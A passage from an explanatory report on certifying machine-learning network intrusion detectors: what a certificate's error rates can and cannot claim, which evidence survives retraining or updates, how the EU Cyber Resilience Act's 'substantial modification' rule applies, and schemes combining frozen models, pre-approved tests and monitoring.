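| Port scans | 57 of 60 detected (at least 87%) | Same |
| Web floods | 60 of 60 detected (at least 95%) | Same |
| False cases in 30 days | 5, 8 and 14 (at most 0.36, 0.49 and 0.73 a day) | Analysts' review of every case |
| Attacker within fixed limits | For 990 of 1,000 sampled SSH flows, no mix of up to 20 extra packets and 200 milliseconds of delay per packet stops the alert | Exact proof covering every feature these changes affect |
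| Attacker who adapts | 47 of 50 altered SSH campaigns detected, after up to 1,000 queries each | Campaigns sent as packets; server logs show that every password arrived |
| Exclusions | Other attack types, thresholds and models; wireless and industrial networks; campaigns longer than a day | – |

A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. The code changes if anyone alters the file, so it identifies the model the laboratory tested even if the vendor forgets to change the version number.

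The chance that at least one of the certificate's six confidence bounds is wrong could be as high as 30%, so an assessor who wanted 95% confidence in all six together would need stricter bounds or more campaigns. The result of 47 out of 50 also does not guarantee similar performance against a better attacker.

Some other lines would be attractive to buyers, but no assessor could fill them in honestly:

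| Line | Why it has to stay empty | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate for unknown attacks | Nobody can take a random sample of future attacks | Results for named held-out families, which describe the vendor's training method |
| False alarms on the buyer's network | Three networks that agreed to a test don't represent all others | A trial on that network |
| Share of alerts that are real | It depends on how often the buyer is attacked | A calculation for several attack rates |
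| Resistance to any attacker | An attacker with no limits can imitate normal traffic | Results for stated limits |
| No backdoor in the model | A search can only fail to find one | The search method and records of the data's origin |
| Date until which the error rates hold | Future traffic is unknown | The test dates and the date of the next test |

A scheme can still set an expiry date, but it is an administrative deadline for the vendor to seek recertification, and the error rates may change before then.

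### Which evidence survives a change

The vendor may want to ship an update a day after the assessor signs the certificate. How much of the evidence still applies depends on what the update changes.

Retraining undermines a certificate more than any other change. The detection results, the false-case counts and the proof apply only to the old model, and Zaro's experiments showed that two models with the same design, trained on the same recordings, can differ enormously in performance on an unseen attack. The attack scripts and the label audit remain usable, so a second test should cost less than the first.

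Assessing a new threshold takes much less work if the laboratory kept the model's score for every flow. The laboratory can then recount the alerts at 0.60 instead of 0.71 without rerunning any attacks. But analysts would still have to review the extra cases, and the solver would have to repeat the proof. If the vendor picked the new threshold because it looked best on these scores, the assessor would also need to test it on new traffic.

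New signatures do not affect the figures in the sample certificate, because the assessor tested the product with signatures switched off. The customer will see more false cases than the certificate lists, because both the signatures and the machine-learning component raise alerts.

Even a security patch to the packet parser could change the features. To check, the assessor can replay the recorded packets through the old and new versions. The detection results still apply if every flow produces identical features, but someone has to investigate the cause if even a few differ.

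Drift can occur without an update. The certified product stays the same while the traffic around it changes, so checking the vendor's files will not reveal the problem.

### When the Cyber Resilience Act requires a new assessment

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change to a product already on the market that affects its compliance with the security requirements in Part I of Annex I or modifies the intended purpose for which it was assessed, according to the definition quoted in Springlex's *Article 26 Guidance*.

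Recital 39 of the Act (EUR-Lex) applies this to software. An update is substantial if it changes the intended purpose in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, changes the nature of the hazard, or raises the level of cybersecurity risk. A security update that only reduces risk and keeps the same purpose is not substantial, even if it changes the product's performance.

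The law treats a substantially modified product as a new one that needs a fresh conformity assessment. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance that the Commission adopted in July, manufacturers don't have to repeat tests on parts the change doesn't affect, and whoever makes the substantial modification legally becomes the manufacturer. A reseller that rebuilt a detector for its clients could therefore take on the manufacturer's duties.

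No official list covers learned detectors, and each case needs its own assessment. A plain reading suggests the following:

| Change | Substantial under the Act? | Do the sample certificate's error rates still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| New signatures | Probably not | Yes, for the learned part |
| Different threshold | Probably not | No |
| Retraining with the same features and purpose | Probably not, if the manufacturer foresaw it | No |
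| Automatic blocking of traffic | Probably, unless the manufacturer foresaw it | Perhaps, but a false alarm now does more harm |
| Sending customers' traffic to the vendor for training | Possibly, because it adds new risks | Only until the vendor changes the model |
| Drift | No, because the product hasn't changed | Uncertain |

The second and third rows are harder to judge. Annex I doesn't specify a detection rate, so a retrained model that misses twice as many attacks may still comply with it. A regulator could argue that such an update raises the level of cybersecurity risk because the customer's network is now less safe. The manufacturer could reply that the product itself is as secure as before, and the wording supports both arguments.

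The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a March draft that the July guidance replaced, gives the example of a company that releases version 1.0.0 of a program on 1 January 2028 and version 1.0.1 two weeks later. If the update is not a substantial modification, both versions legally count as having reached the market on 1 January. Buyers of a detector could likewise receive versions that contain quite different models but share one conformity assessment.

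A second rule, in Annex VIII, may cover some of these changes. A manufacturer with a type-examination certificate must tell the notified body about any modification that may affect conformity or the conditions for the certificate's validity, and the body must approve the modification in an addition to the certificate. If one of those conditions specified the model's fingerprint, every retraining would need approval. It is unclear whether a notified body could insist on such a condition, because the requirements it enforces don't cover detection. A voluntary scheme or a hospital's purchasing contract could include the condition without legal difficulty.

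### Frozen models, pre-approved changes and monitoring

A scheme could handle change in three main ways.

| Approach | How it works | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | The certificate covers one model, and any new model needs a full test | 180 campaigns and 90 days of network trials per model | The model ages |
| Pre-approved change procedure | The assessor approves the retraining method and the tests in advance | A stock of unseen campaigns | Some bad models will pass |
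| Continuous monitoring | The vendor or buyer keeps checking the product in use | Staff time at every site | It reveals few missed attacks |

A frozen model gives the clearest certificate. The vendor can still patch the rest of the software, as the Act requires, as long as the features stay the same. Agogino and colleagues describe the equivalent for aircraft, where a new fixed model replaces the old one after a set period. But attacks and traffic change while the model stays fixed. On the busy link that Viegas and colleagues studied, a random forest's detection rate fell by half in five months. Frequent replacement isn't practical, because if a vendor retrained every month, each model would be due for replacement by the time it finished the 30-day trial.

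With a pre-approved procedure, the vendor and the assessor agree beforehand on the sources of new training data, the training program, the tests and the conditions for returning to the old model. The EU AI Act contains this idea. Under Recital 128, reprinted in DATUREX's *Recital 128*, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the conformity assessment covered them. The recital concerns high-risk AI systems, so it doesn't apply to most intrusion detectors. Even for high-risk systems, the details are unsettled. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that official guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation and that lawmakers had moved the high-risk duties to late 2027 or 2028.

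Suppose the agreed test for SSH password guessing uses 60 unseen campaigns and allows four misses. A model that truly detects 85% of campaigns would pass about 4% of the time. If a vendor submitted 12 such models in a year, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%. A good model that truly detects 95% of campaigns would fail about 18% of the time. A larger test reduces both error rates but costs more.

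The campaigns also have to be new each time, because otherwise the vendor learns from every failure. The July guidance is similar for security testing in general. According to Orrick, manufacturers can't just repeat the same tests during the support period and must review whether new threats require new ones. Even new campaigns won't reveal a planted backdoor, so the procedure needs strict control over who can add training data.

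Only monitoring can detect drift between tests. Software can check whether packet sizes, timing or the number of alerts have changed since certification. Such a change shows that conditions differ, but someone still has to plant attacks to find out whether the detector is missing more of them. If a site plants 20 campaigns and calls for a review after four misses, a fall in the true detection rate from 95% to 80% will trigger a review only about 59% of the time. A patient attacker could also change the traffic so gradually that no single week looks unusual.

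For most products, a combination would be best. The vendor would freeze the model between releases, perhaps two a year, and run pre-approved tests on each new release using unseen campaigns. Monitoring would run throughout, and a large shift in traffic or several missed campaigns would bring the next test forward. Each release would get a new fingerprint and a new table of results. If a model failed, the vendor would keep shipping the previous one, with its original test dates still on the certificate so buyers could see its age.
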